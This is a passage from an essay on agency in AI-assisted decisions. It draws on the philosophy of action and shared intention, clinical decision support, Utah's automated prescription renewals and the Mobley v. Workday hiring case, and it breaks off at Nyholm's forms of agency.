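# Agency in AI-Assisted Decisions: Who Takes Part, What the Machine Decides and What Users Know

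## Why AI-assisted decisions need a new account of agency

An AI-assisted decision is one in which someone uses the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, whether or not a person makes the final choice. Hospitals, employers, banks and insurers make such decisions, and so do people who ask a chatbot whether a symptom is urgent. In many of these cases the software is a decision support system, which takes in data about a case and gives a person a diagnosis, prediction or recommendation to use in deciding. Medicine has used computerised systems of this kind for decades. More data, more computing power and advances in machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, have made these systems more powerful and harder to understand. These changes have also made it harder to say who decided on a treatment when a physician and a program both contributed to it. Answering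 that question requires an account of agency (the capacity to act) and of what it means to decide.

### One treatment decision in three versions

In a hypothetical case, a physician has to decide whether to start a patient recovering from surgery on an anticoagulant, a drug that lowers the risk of a blood clot but raises the risk of bleeding. Neither risk is negligible for this patient. The hospital has a system that estimates both risks from his data and recommends whether to start the drug.

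How much this leaves for the physician to do depends on the system's design. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Yu, Beam and Kohane, 2018) distinguishes three types of clinical system by how information flows through them: conventional, integrative and fully automated. Braun, Hummel and colleagues built an ethical argument on this classification in a journal article (online in 2020, in print in 2021). Their summary for a wider readership, *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making*, compares the conventional type to a stethoscope or an ultrasound device.

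In the conventional version of the ward case, the program takes the patient's data as input and returns "start" or "withhold", which the physician considers along with everything else she knows. In the integrative version, the system requests and gathers the data itself, presents its result to her and writes it into the patient's electronic health record. She still makes the decision, but she has not chosen the evidence, and a colleague who opens the record may find the system's result there before her own note. In the fully automated version, the system evaluates the patient's condition, selects one of the two options and updates the record without any clinician taking part.

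In 2020 the third version was a limiting case. Something close to it now exists in Utah. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that residents there can have an AI chatbot called Doctronic refill their prescriptions online. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox" in which officials can waive laws for AI companies. Physicians reviewed every refill in the first phase, and the company planned to move to full automation. A refill continues a treatment that a clinician began, so it is an easier question than the one on the ward, but the question is still whether a particular patient should take a particular drug.

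### From changed relations to shared agency

Braun and colleagues start by considering the people around the machine rather than by asking what sort of thing the machine is. They claim that a decision support system changes how the parties in a clinic deal with one another, and they trace this change through three relations.

One is the relation between clinician and machine. Ordinarily, the physician uses her knowledge and experience to guide the patient through the available care. A machine's recommendation supplements both, but it can also alter her decisional authority, her standing to settle the matter, because it shapes what others expect of her and what she must justify. If the system recommends an anticoagulant and she withholds it, the burden of proof may shift to her.

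AI also changes the relation between clinician and patient. Under the ideal of shared decision-making, the two exchange evidence and preferences and decide together, so the physician was never the sole decision-maker. The system's output gives them more evidence to weigh. Suppose the patient fears a bleed more than a clot, and the physician was ready to respect that. They now also have to consider the system's assessment, which may contradict theirs and whose quality neither can easily check.

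A new relation arises between patient and machine. The patient supplies data, which may help to train and refine the system, and the system in turn shapes his care. In the conventional version, the physician can still lead the conversation with him. In the integrative version, no clinician is directly involved in gathering the data, and in the fully automated version, none is present for the decision either. The four authors leave open whether this would give patients new ways to participate or expose them to new harms, though they see a particular danger for vulnerable patients who have no concrete idea how the system reached its result.

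The next step runs from these changes to the claim that agency is now shared. People in a clinic already depend on one another's reflection and judgement. A decision support system adds a contribution that affects the physician's judgement, shapes it and sometimes conflicts with it, long before anyone automates the whole process. It then becomes unclear who is guiding the decision, in which ways and on what grounds. To deal with that, the argument concludes, we need "a refined account of agency", and such an account has to meet three demands:

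1. It must "illuminate the range of agents involved" in applications of these systems.
2. It must define "in which sense the machine affects and accelerates decisions", and whether it perhaps has the ability to decide on its own.
3. It must reconsider "how informed individuals can be presumed to be" about how these systems work and the processes they are part of.

On the ward, the first demand is to establish whether the list of agents includes only the physician and the patient or also the developers, the hospital and the system. The second is to establish what the system contributes to the choice between starting and withholding. The third concerns what a hospital or a court may assume the physician and the patient know, rather than what they do know. This question is pressing where even the makers of a system cannot tell why it gave a certain output.

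The second step of the argument is weaker than the first. The stethoscope also changed how physicians deal with patients, and nobody infers that stethoscopes have a share in agency. The argument needs a further premise to get from changed relations to shared agency, and the ward case suggests one. A physician must interpret the sound from a stethoscope before it bears on any treatment, whereas the system gives her an answer to the very question she has to settle. That difference is enough to make it sensible to ask who decided. It does not show that she and the system act together, as two people do when they carry a sofa, which is what philosophers usually mean by shared agency. Braun and his co-authors use the term more loosely, for contributions that depend on one another, and that sense is all they need to show that the old picture of a single decision-maker is inadequate.

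They call for the account without supplying it. After the three demands, they mention two legal proposals, to ascribe agency to the systems or to require a human "in the loop" for certain decisions. They then turn to responsibility and to meaningful human control, a standard that requires human control to be more than formal. In discussing that standard, they hold that human agents keep decisional authority and that the systems are auxiliary tools. This is a view about how clinics should arrange things. A hospital could adopt it whether the system was a full agent or not an agent at all, so it does not supply the missing account.

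Newer systems have made the lack of an adequate account of agency more noticeable. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) consider networks of AI agents, programs that divide a complex task among themselves and carry it out, for example by ordering tests or adjusting doses. Clinics have so far tried only a few. Earlier AI had already added a third party to the relationship between patient and physician, and they argue that such a network could add several artificial agents and their interactions with one another. "In that sense, the network acts, not merely informs", they write, though whether "acts" is the right word depends on what counts as an action.

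### What it takes to be an agent

In a very broad sense, anything that brings about a change acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a fire, which acts on the log it burns. The system on the ward acts in this sense, but so does the anticoagulant, which makes the sense too broad to draw any useful distinction.

Philosophers therefore mostly use "agency" in a narrower sense. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception, a being is an agent if and only if it can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for reasons. Unintentional actions also count if they derive from intentional ones. If you turn on a light and this alerts a burglar, you alerted the burglar, even though you did not mean to. Likewise, if the physician starts the anticoagulant and the patient bleeds as a result,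 causing the bleed is something she did.

The standard conception does not explain what makes an action intentional. The most widely accepted explanation, the standard causal theory, goes back to a 1963 essay by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. An action has what Davidson called a primary reason, which is a desire for some end paired with a belief that the action will serve it. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, which would give him an equally good reason to go. Davidson argued that the haircut is the reason Larry went because his desire for one and his belief that he could get it there caused him to go.

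Davidson's point applies to assisted decisions. Suppose the physician wants to spare the patient a clot and believes the drug will do so, but also wants to avoid an argument with the head of her department and believes that agreeing with the system will prevent one. Either pair of desire and belief would make sense of her starting the drug. The complaint that she "just followed the machine" is then a claim about which of her reasons caused her to start it, and it can be true even when the reason she writes in the record is a good one.

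Davidson saw that a fitting desire and belief can cause a movement without making it intentional. He described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers have offered many repairs to the account, such as requiring that the desire or intention keep guiding the movement while it happens, but they have not agreed on one. Many now also treat intentions as central and as distinct from desires and beliefs.

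If the causal theory is right, a machine's agency depends on whether it has internal states that function as beliefs, desires and intentions, and whether these states cause its outputs in the right way. Some philosophers require less and hold that we may ascribe such states to anything if doing so lets us predict its behaviour successfully.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had offered a different account in 1957. She held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. A man moving his arm up and down might say, when asked why, that he is operating a pump, and when asked why he is doing that, that he is pumping water. Each answer gives a description under which he acts intentionally, and the series shows how he orders means to ends. If he replies instead that he was not aware he was pumping water, he is not doing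 that intentionally. Anscombe concluded that an agent has practical knowledge of what she is doing, which does not depend on observing herself. Someone writing on a board, for example, knows what she is writing without looking at it, though anyone else would have to look.

If the integrative system also drafted orders, a physician might sign a dozen at once without noticing the anticoagulant among them. Asked why she was starting it, she would say she did not know she was. She signed intentionally, and her signature started the drug, but she did not start it intentionally. Davidson and Anscombe would both accept this, but Davidson would explain it by what caused her to sign, and Anscombe by her not knowing that she was starting the drug. Anscombe's critics doubt that every intentional action requires such knowledge. They also point out that "I didn't realise" usually expresses complete unawareness,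 so such replies prove less than they seem to. The example still shows a link between the second and third demands, because if Anscombe was right, how much a physician knows about what she is doing partly determines whether she is doing it intentionally.

All of these views may be too demanding to count simpler creatures as agents. In 2009 work discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a notion of minimal agency that requires no mental states. A minimal agent is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that acts by itself according to a goal or norm. It does so by regulating its exchanges with the environment and maintaining its own metabolism. Bacteria meet this standard, but a program does not because it has no metabolism to maintain. Barandiaran and colleagues concluded that artificial systems were still far from meeting it. Others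 avoid a yes-or-no answer by giving each system an agency profile, a set of levels on several dimensions. The physician is an agent on every one of these accounts, but whether the system on the ward is one depends on the account.

### What it takes to decide

An agent can do many things intentionally without deciding to do them. People who unlock their office every morning do it intentionally, but Haggard, Mele and colleagues observe in *Free Will Lexicon* that they typically do not choose to, partly because they are in no doubt about what to do. A physician who accepts the system's recommendations out of habit also acts intentionally each time she clicks, but on a given morning she may not decide anything.

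Alfred Mele, a philosopher of action who directed the lexicon, has given the most widely used account of what is missing. On his account, deciding to do something is actively forming an intention to do it, in a single moment. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, quotes Mele's warning not to confuse this with any process that leads up to it, such as deliberation. If deciding is an intentional action, some intention must lie behind it. But it seems odd to say that the physician first intended to decide to start the drug, because she would then have already settled the matter. Mele's answer to this puzzle is that she intends to settle the practical question of what to do, whichever way it comes out.

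Michael Bratman, who made plans and intentions central to the theory of action, pointed out that an intention ends deliberation and lets a person make other plans around it. Someone torn between two holiday destinations may still think them equally good after settling on one, and can then book a hotel. So judging that one option is better is distinct from deciding to take it, and either can occur without the other. A recommendation resembles the judgement. When the system on the ward rates "start" above "withhold", someone or something still has to decide whether this patient will receive the drug.

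The lexicon distinguishes deciding what to do from deciding that something is true, and medicine involves both. A program that classifies a mole as malignant has at most decided that something is true. Whether to remove the mole is a further question, and the patient's wishes matter to it in a way they do not matter to the diagnosis. Reports that a machine "decides" often conflate the two kinds of deciding.

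Some philosophers doubt that decisions are actions. Shepherd, who thinks they are, explains the difficulty. Before deciding, an agent has no definite idea of what she will decide, so it is hard to see what could guide her to decide one way rather than another. Galen Strawson has concluded that most decisions are a kind of rational reflex, which people merely experience as something they do. Shepherd replies that the agent's control comes from skilled deliberation and from the attention that carries over into the decision. The dispute matters for assisted decisions because, if Strawson is right, whatever control the physician has must lie in the deliberation beforehand, which is the stage at which the machine's recommendation enters.

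To decide, then, is to settle a practical question by selecting one of several options. This definition is wider than Mele's because it does not require an intention. Mele's definition rules out decisions by a system without intentions, while the wider one leaves open whether such a system can decide.

### Ability, authority and influence

"The machine decides" can mean that the system is able to settle a question (decision-making ability), that it has the standing to settle it (decisional authority), or that its output affects how a person settles it (influence). A system's ability doesn't depend on anyone's permission, whereas its authority is granted by people or institutions, who can withdraw it. Its influence depends on how people respond to its output.

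The public summary by Braun and colleagues comes close to distinguishing influence, ability and authority when it asks whether a system does, could or should attain "quasi-agential features and authority in its own right". Their second demand is less careful. "Affects" refers to influence and "the ability to decide on its own" to ability, but the demand leaves out authority, even though the fully automated version differs from the other two largely because someone has authorized the system to make the final decision. "Accelerates" refers to the pace of a decision, which is a separate matter from all three.

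Organisations have long distinguished between what their staff can do and what they are authorised to do. A junior doctor may be able to perform a procedure and still need a signature first. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply this distinction to AI systems in a framework written for the oil company ExxonMobil, with one scale for what a system can do and another for what the company allows it to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, likewise treat autonomy as a design choice. A developer can make a capable agent stop regularly for a user's feedback, or let a weaker one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. Zheng and colleagues argue that a firm should allow a system no more autonomy than its assessed capability supports, which is a sensible rule, but an institution can still grant more.

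In Utah's prescription-renewal programme, the AI gains authority after set numbers of requests. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that, under the programme's design, Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone, passing a request to a clinician only where its rules require it. The software can be the same at request 251 as at request 250, but its answer now takes effect before a physician has seen it. The company has reported 97 per cent agreement with human doctors. If that figure holds up, it is evidence of the system's ability, but it does not settle who should make the final decision. In March 2026, according to Perrone, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to halt the programme because of the risks of renewing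 drugs automatically. Having authority to renew prescriptions also does not mean the AI always uses it, since it completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September.

Influence is harder to see from the outside because no rule or contract records it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems structure the choices open to people, and so can in effect make decisions even where people formally keep final authority. Interviews and workplace cases also suggest this, though the arrangements vary. In the clinical cases in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), systems suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies, while clinicians made the final decision and remained accountable for it. In other cases, the system had authority over the decision and workers had to explain the result to customers. In still others, the organisation expected professionals to start from the system's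 recommendation when making their own decisions. That expectation gave the recommendation influence even though nobody had transferred any authority to the system.

In versions of the ward case, the ability to decide, the authority to decide and influence on what physicians do can each occur without the other two. Suppose the hospital tests its system for six months. The system receives every patient's data, selects "start" or "withhold" as reliably as the best physicians on the staff, and stores the result in a file that nobody opens until the trial ends. If selecting well between options is enough for the ability to decide, the system has that ability, but it has no authority and does not affect what any physician does.

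Suppose next that the hospital uses the fully automated version for night-time cases and its rules treat the output as final, but a fault has fixed that output at "start", whatever the data. The system has authority under those rules, but it cannot decide, because it no longer selects between options. It also does not influence anyone's decision about the drug, because no person makes one at night. It may do patients a great deal of harm, but influence here means an effect on a human decision.

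A machine can influence decisions without having the ability or the standing to make them. This would happen in the conventional version if a programming error replaced the risk estimate with a random number. The physician would still have the last word and use it conscientiously. She would read the chart, talk to the patient and look at the number, which would sway her on close calls. A random number generator can't weigh the risk of a clot against the risk of a bleed, and it has no standing on the ward. The hospital could truthfully say that its physicians make the decisions, but some patients would receive the drug, and others would go without it, because of the number on her screen.

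## Which agents take part in a decision

Several people and organisations besides the physician affect whether the patient on the ward receives the anticoagulant. The patient can refuse it. Nurses take some of the measurements the system uses and would give him the drug. The hospital bought the system, a developer built it, and other hospitals supplied the patient records used to train it. An insurer may refuse to pay for the drug, and a regulator determines whether anyone may sell it. Including the physician and the system, there are nine possible participants in the decision, and how many of them actually take part depends on what taking part requires.

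### Three tests for taking part

The most inclusive test counts everyone who contributed causally to the outcome. All nine candidates can pass it, but so can the surgeon whose operation created the risk of a clot, the chemists who developed the drug and the thousands of former patients whose records trained the model. Counting only those who made a difference excludes few of these people, because the physician might have chosen differently if the model had learned from other records. It can also exclude people who plainly took part, such as a committee member who votes with a large majority and so makes no difference to the result. We can use causal histories to trace an error, but not to determine who decided.

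A stricter test is whether someone had a role in settling the question. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List separates people who merely contribute causally to what an organisation or an AI system does from people who enact it, authorise it or design the arrangement that produces it. He uses this distinction to work out when people are responsible, but it also helps identify participants. The physician enacts the decision when she orders the drug. The hospital's managers authorised the use of the system on her ward. The developer has a design role if it set the level of risk at which the program recommends "start". The hospitals that supplied the records have none of these roles, because they had no say in how the program would weigh one risk against another.

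The developer settled a general question about everyone whose risks fall within a certain range, without knowing of this patient, and left the decision about her or him to the physician. The developer's part in that decision is large if the physician always follows the system, because the general answer then settles the particular case too, and small if she treats the output as one consideration among many. An agent's role in a decision is therefore a matter of degree, and it can change with the staff's habits even when the software stays the same.

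The role test can leave out the patient. In the fully automated version, the system selects an option and nobody has to ask him, so he has no part in deciding whether to take a drug that could save or kill him. That may be an accurate description of what happened, but it doesn't show that leaving him out is wrong.

A test based on having a stake in the result includes the patient again, but it also includes the drug's manufacturer, the insurer's shareholders and any relative who stands to inherit, even if they did nothing. Having a stake does not show that someone took part, so the role test is the better guide to who did. A stake can still give someone a claim to take part, so stakes help to identify who should have. When someone has a great deal at stake and no role, the hospital may have arranged the decision badly.

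Here is how the candidates fare in the integrative version, in which the system gathers the data and the physician chooses:

| Candidate | Causal contribution | Role in settling the question | Stake in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Yes | Selects the option | Professional and legal |
| Patient | Yes | Only if someone involves him | His health and perhaps his life |
| Nurses | Yes | Only if they question the order | Professional |
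| Hospital | Yes | Authorises the system and sets rules for its use | Financial and legal |
| Developer | Yes | Sets how the program weighs the risks | Commercial |
| Suppliers of training data | Yes | None | Little or none |
| Insurer | If its terms affect the choice | Only if it rules out an option | Financial |
| Regulator | Yes | Limits the options for all patients | None in this case |
| System | Yes | Recommends an option | None, unless it has interests of its own |

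### Organisations as agents

Five of the candidates are organisations. List thinks a statement like "the hospital authorised the system" can be literally true, rather than shorthand for what certain managers did. Building on earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit, he sets three conditions for being an intentional agent. An agent has representations of how things are, which work as beliefs, and motivations about how things should be, which work as desires or goals. It can also act on its environment to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A hospital arguably meets all three conditions if its audits show how many surgical patients develop clots, its board has resolved to halve that number, and it buys software and changes its procedures to do so.

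List argues that calling an organisation an agent is more than a metaphor, and he bases this on how social scientists explain behaviour. Economists treat firms as agents that pursue profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. If we cannot explain an organisation's behaviour without ascribing agency to it, he says, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is an agent, much as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. The argument does not cover every group of people. Treating the pedestrians on a street as a single agent explains nothing, and workers on strike act together without necessarily forming an agent distinct from the individual workers.

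An obvious objection is that a hospital's agency is nothing more than its members' agency, because it can act only if some of them act, and what they do determines what it does. List replies that contributing to a group's action is different from performing it. He also cites formal results, some from his own work with Pettit, showing that a group with consistent views cannot in general form its view on each question solely from its members' views on that question.

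Suppose, for example, that three people must decide whether the hospital should adopt the system, and its rules require adoption if and only if the system is accurate for local patients, safe in use and affordable. Each member doubts a different condition, so all three think the hospital should not adopt the system. But they vote on the conditions one at a time, and each passes by two votes to one. The committee therefore concludes that the system meets all three conditions, which no member believes, and the hospital adopts it.

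The example doesn't excuse the members, who each had an authorising role alongside the hospital's because they knew the rule and cast the votes. The argument from explanation is less secure than the formal results, because economists may treat a firm as a single agent merely for convenience, and a more detailed account of its staff might explain as much. Including the hospital is still useful in practice, because it can withdraw the system even if the people who approved it have left.

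List's main purpose is to draw a parallel between group agents and AI. Corporations and sophisticated AI systems are both distinct from any individual human, and can pursue goals and change the social world. He suggests that a group agent is a special case of an AI system, with social rather than electronic hardware. If a hospital can be an agent by meeting the three conditions, then not being human isn't enough to disqualify a program.

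A hospital consists partly of its members and acts through them, whereas developers create a system and may then have nothing more to do with it. List compares developers to the parents of an adult, who helped make him who he is but do not perform his actions. The comparison suits a system that operates with considerable autonomy much better than it suits the conventional version on the ward, which only returns a result when someone enters data. List allows that some weaker systems are best seen as advanced tools.

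### The patient as a partner in reasoning

In many accounts of shared decision-making, the physician supplies the evidence and the patient supplies the preferences. Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, argue that this gives patients too small a role. They want clinicians to treat patients as "fellow workers" who help interpret a system's output. The phrase comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which reasoning is a social activity where the parties listen to each other and accept one another's valid points.

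On the ward, the patient might mention that he bled heavily after having a tooth out in another country years ago, and that no hospital has a record of it. This is evidence, rather than a preference, and he may be the only person who can supply it. It indicates that the system has underestimated his risk of bleeding. Salloch and Eriksen discuss a case in which ignoring such testimony does harm. Some programs predict a patient's risk of opioid misuse, and a clinician who trusts the score over the patient may deny him pain relief he needs.

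By asking questions, patients could also help counter automation bias, clinicians' tendency to follow automated recommendations uncritically, sometimes even when their own judgement was better. Salloch and Eriksen report that warning clinicians about the bias, or making them more accountable, has done little to reduce it. Letting clinicians experience a system's failures helps somewhat, but mostly with the kind of recommendation that failed. Salloch and Eriksen suggest that a patient who asks why he needs a drug would put a different sort of pressure on the physician, because she would have to find her own reasons. They cite research in which people thought in a more balanced way when they expected to have to justify themselves but didn't know what kind of reasons they would need. Since accountability has helped clinicians little so far, a trial would have to test whether patients' questions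 work better.

Salloch and Eriksen consider the objection that their ideal is too ambitious, since some patients can't reason with a physician. They answer that the ideal has to adapt to circumstances, as other ethical principles do, and that parts of it already exist in practice. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a sedated patient still needs someone to speak for him. They also deny that the ideal shifts the burden onto patients. A physician can treat a patient as able to give and respond to reasons without making the patient liable if the treatment goes wrong.

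### The software vendor: *Mobley v. Workday*

Job applicants usually take less part in decisions than patients do, since employers do not consult them about whether to reject them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use screening software from the vendor Workday. He got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination. Workday answered that the laws he relied on did not cover a software vendor.

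Judge Rita Lin let the central claims proceed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal employment discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, meaning someone who acts on the employer's behalf. Lin held that a company can become an employer's agent when the employer delegates a function to it that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. On Mobley's account, Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying the employers' criteria by rote.

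Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and then removes everyone over forty. The spreadsheet contributes causally to the result but does not help determine whom to hire, so its vendor is not the employer's agent. Nor is the provider of the email service that delivers the rejections. This reasoning is very close to the role test, but it concerns the company's legal position. Lin did not have to decide whether the software was an agent in the philosophical sense, because what counted was the function that employers had delegated, whether a person or a program carried it out.

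She also gave an example of what could go wrong if the law did not cover vendors. Suppose a vendor deliberately builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that use it do not know. The employers would lack the knowledge required for a claim of intentional discrimination, so without liability for agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable.

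The ruling did not establish that Workday's software rejected anyone, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they add up to a plausible claim. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate. She also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it found candidates for employers.

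The case has since grown, and no court has yet decided who is right. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reported that in June 2026 she let claims under California law go ahead, and also a claim that the software uses signs of disability such as gaps in employment. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on the age claims. The plaintiffs asked her in September to certify the case as a class action. In November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the group pursuing the age claim. She will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

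Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's latest arguments. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions [the plaintiffs] challenge" and says that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject. This would not be a complete answer under Lin's test, because the software can affect which applications a recruiter reads even if she makes the final decision on each of them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the age group. If that is right, it is a much more serious problem for the plaintiffs, because software that never assessed an applicant had no role in rejecting him.

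The company adds that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported figures that the plaintiffs attribute to a Workday witness. Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, and there were more than 27 million job offers, or about one for every thirteen applications. Determining whether the features made a difference would require comparing how often similar applicants advanced with and without them.

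Lin's contrast is also useful for treatment on a hospital ward, although these employment laws do not apply there. If the hospital's own specialists wrote the rule for weighing the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding, and the program only does the arithmetic, the developer resembles the maker of the spreadsheet. If the program uses a rule it learned from data, which nobody at the hospital chose, the hospital has handed over part of the judgement and the developer takes part in the decision.

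### AI agents that use other AI agents

So far, there has been a single system between the developer and the physician. Ranisch and Salloch consider networks in which a primary AI agent typically divides up a task and directs several specialised agents. In a hypothetical case they cite, a woman with pelvic pain consults such a network. One agent handles her symptoms and the data from her wearable device, others cover surgery, radiology and pathology, and others arrange appointments or advise on insurance. The agents may exchange messages in ordinary language, which people can read afterwards, though much of this may happen in the background.

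In a network, the user of a system's output can be a program as well as a person. On the ward, a primary agent might get the patient's risk of a clot from one specialised agent and his risk of bleeding from another, and then recommend "start" to the physician. The primary agent is a user of the two specialised agents, just as the physician is a user of the primary agent. If the bleeding agent relies on an out-of-date kidney test, its error passes to the primary agent, and the physician may see only a confident recommendation. Ranisch and Salloch warn that errors can compound in this way, so that the weakest agent limits the reliability of the whole network.

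The role test must apply to each link in such a chain. An agent that estimates the risk of bleeding answers a factual question, and something else still has to weigh its answer. An agent that checks insurance cover helps to settle what the patient will receive if it removes a costly drug from the options before the primary agent compares them. Different companies may have built these agents, so the chain can add developers as well as programs to the list of participants. That makes it harder to say who is responsible, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

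The network as a whole may also be an agent. List observes that researchers studying systems of several artificial agents have mostly examined how the agents interact, and less often whether the whole system is an agent. His three conditions for agency apply to a network as they do to a hospital. A network could keep a record of the patient's condition, aim to prevent a clot and order tests for that purpose, even if each program in it could only answer one kind of query. A list of only the programs would then omit an agent, just as a list of the hospital's staff omits the hospital.

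## Whether people and machines decide together

Several agents can contribute to one result without acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher John Searle. People scattered around a park run to a shelter in the middle because it has started to rain. In another scenario, the same people make the same movements as dancers in a performance there. Only the dancers are acting together, though nobody could tell this from the movements alone. Similarly, the physician and the system on the ward both contribute to the decision whether to start the anticoagulant, but she might be making that decision with the system or making it alone, using its output.

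### Shared intentions and joint commitments

Most philosophers who write about acting together think that the dancers share an intention and the picnickers do not. They disagree about what sharing an intention involves. Michael Bratman builds it out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. The lecture notes *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* set out the core of his theory, which he published in 1993. Two people share an intention to paint a house, for example, if:

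1. Each of them intends that they paint the house.
2. Each intends that they do so in accordance with, and because of, both of these intentions and subplans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them, so that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Subplans mesh if they can all be carried out. A plan to paint the whole house green does not mesh with a plan to paint it all purple, so the painters must be disposed to adjust their plans to each other. They can have different reasons for painting it. Bratman later added that each person's intention persists only as long as the other's does. Since 1997 he has presented his conditions as sufficient but not necessary, because there may be other ways to share an intention.

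Margaret Gilbert argued in *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009) that people share an intention when and only when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". She thinks that shared intentions are not built from individual ones. Her best-known example comes from *Walking Together*, in which Jack and Sue are out for a walk and Jack draws ahead without noticing. Sue is entitled to rebuke him mildly, and both would expect her to have this right. Gilbert concludes that people who walk together have obligations to each other.

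In Gilbert's *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, a reply to Bratman, a buyer called Dee wants human-like creatures that can carry a heavy table up the steps to her house. Bratman's firm offers creatures that might change their minds halfway up, since anyone can cancel a personal intention. Gilbert's creatures understand that neither of them can end a joint commitment alone, and that each can demand that the other keep going. The parties to a joint commitment therefore have obligations to each other, which consist in their standing to make demands of and rebuke one another. Gilbert does not regard these obligations as moral.

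The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some find it implausible that no one may withdraw from a joint commitment without the others' consent. A patient who has been deciding on a treatment with his physician is a good example, because he may refuse it at any time without her consent. Gilbert could reply that this freedom is part of what the two committed to.

### The physician and the system

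The physician and the patient can meet Bratman's conditions. Each intends that the two of them decide about the drug together. When the patient says how much he fears a bleed, the physician changes what she was going to propose, and each knows what the other is doing.

The conventional system meets none of the conditions. The physician intends to settle the question using the system's output, which is different from intending that she and the system settle it together. Even if we generously grant the system a goal, such as recommending the safer option, that goal concerns its output, not anything it and the physician do together.

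The physician's plans and the program's may fit together, but not because the program adjusts to hers. Suppose she plans to discharge the patient the next day to a remote house, where nobody would notice a bleed in time. A colleague who shared her intention would take this into account, but the program will return the same answer unless a developer included the place of discharge among its inputs. The physician and the program also lack common knowledge, since the program has no information about what she knows or intends. If she gave up on the case, the program would keep producing estimates as long as data arrived.

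Gilbert's account leads to the same conclusion. If the system freezes, the physician may swear at it, but her complaint is against the hospital's technicians or the vendor. She can override it without its agreement. Some systems prompt clinicians to give a reason for an override. Any standing to demand that reason belongs to the hospital, even though the prompt looks like a demand from a partner.

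Newer AI agents come closer to deciding with the physician. An agent could ask about her discharge plans, change its proposal to fit them and say it will check the patient's kidney function in the morning. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability for harm involving AI agents, argues that such agents create a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity, Bratman's term for a demanding form of acting together. The illusion is dangerous when people rely on a mutual commitment that doesn't exist. The physician might plan her own work around the morning check, for example, but the agent's session could end overnight and the check never take place.

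"Illusion" may be too strong for some future systems. Bratman also describes shared intentions by their function, which is to coordinate people's activities and planning and to structure their bargaining. An agent that reliably did all of this throughout a treatment might share an intention in one of the other ways Bratman leaves open. It would still not be jointly committed in Gilbert's sense unless it could owe the physician something.

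Zhang and Varshney argue in *Conceptualizing Agency* that people can act intentionally as part of a team without knowing the whole plan, because they can defer to someone who does. Sailors hauling lines in a storm, for example, can defer to the captain if someone asks why they are doing it. A nurse who administers the anticoagulant can defer to the physician in the same way. Zhang and Varshney deny that anyone can defer like this to an AI system, because it isn't a conscious being with whom one can exchange reasons.

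Their claim about consciousness is open to dispute, but part of the point holds without it. The captain knows what the crew is trying to achieve, whereas the conventional program estimates two risks and has no information about what the physician and the patient want from the treatment. If he asks her why he should take the drug and she refers him to the program, he can get only part of the answer there.

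### Nyholm's case for collaboration

Bratman's conditions suit partners of roughly equal standing. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues for an unequal partnership between people and machines. His examples are automated cars and military robots, which other writers had described as acting on their own, and he thinks this description leads them to worry too much that no one is responsible for the harm the machines do. He classifies agents by the functions they can perform, and distinguishes these forms of agency:

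- **Basic agency** is the pursuit of goals on the basis of representations of the surroundings. A robot has it if it searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
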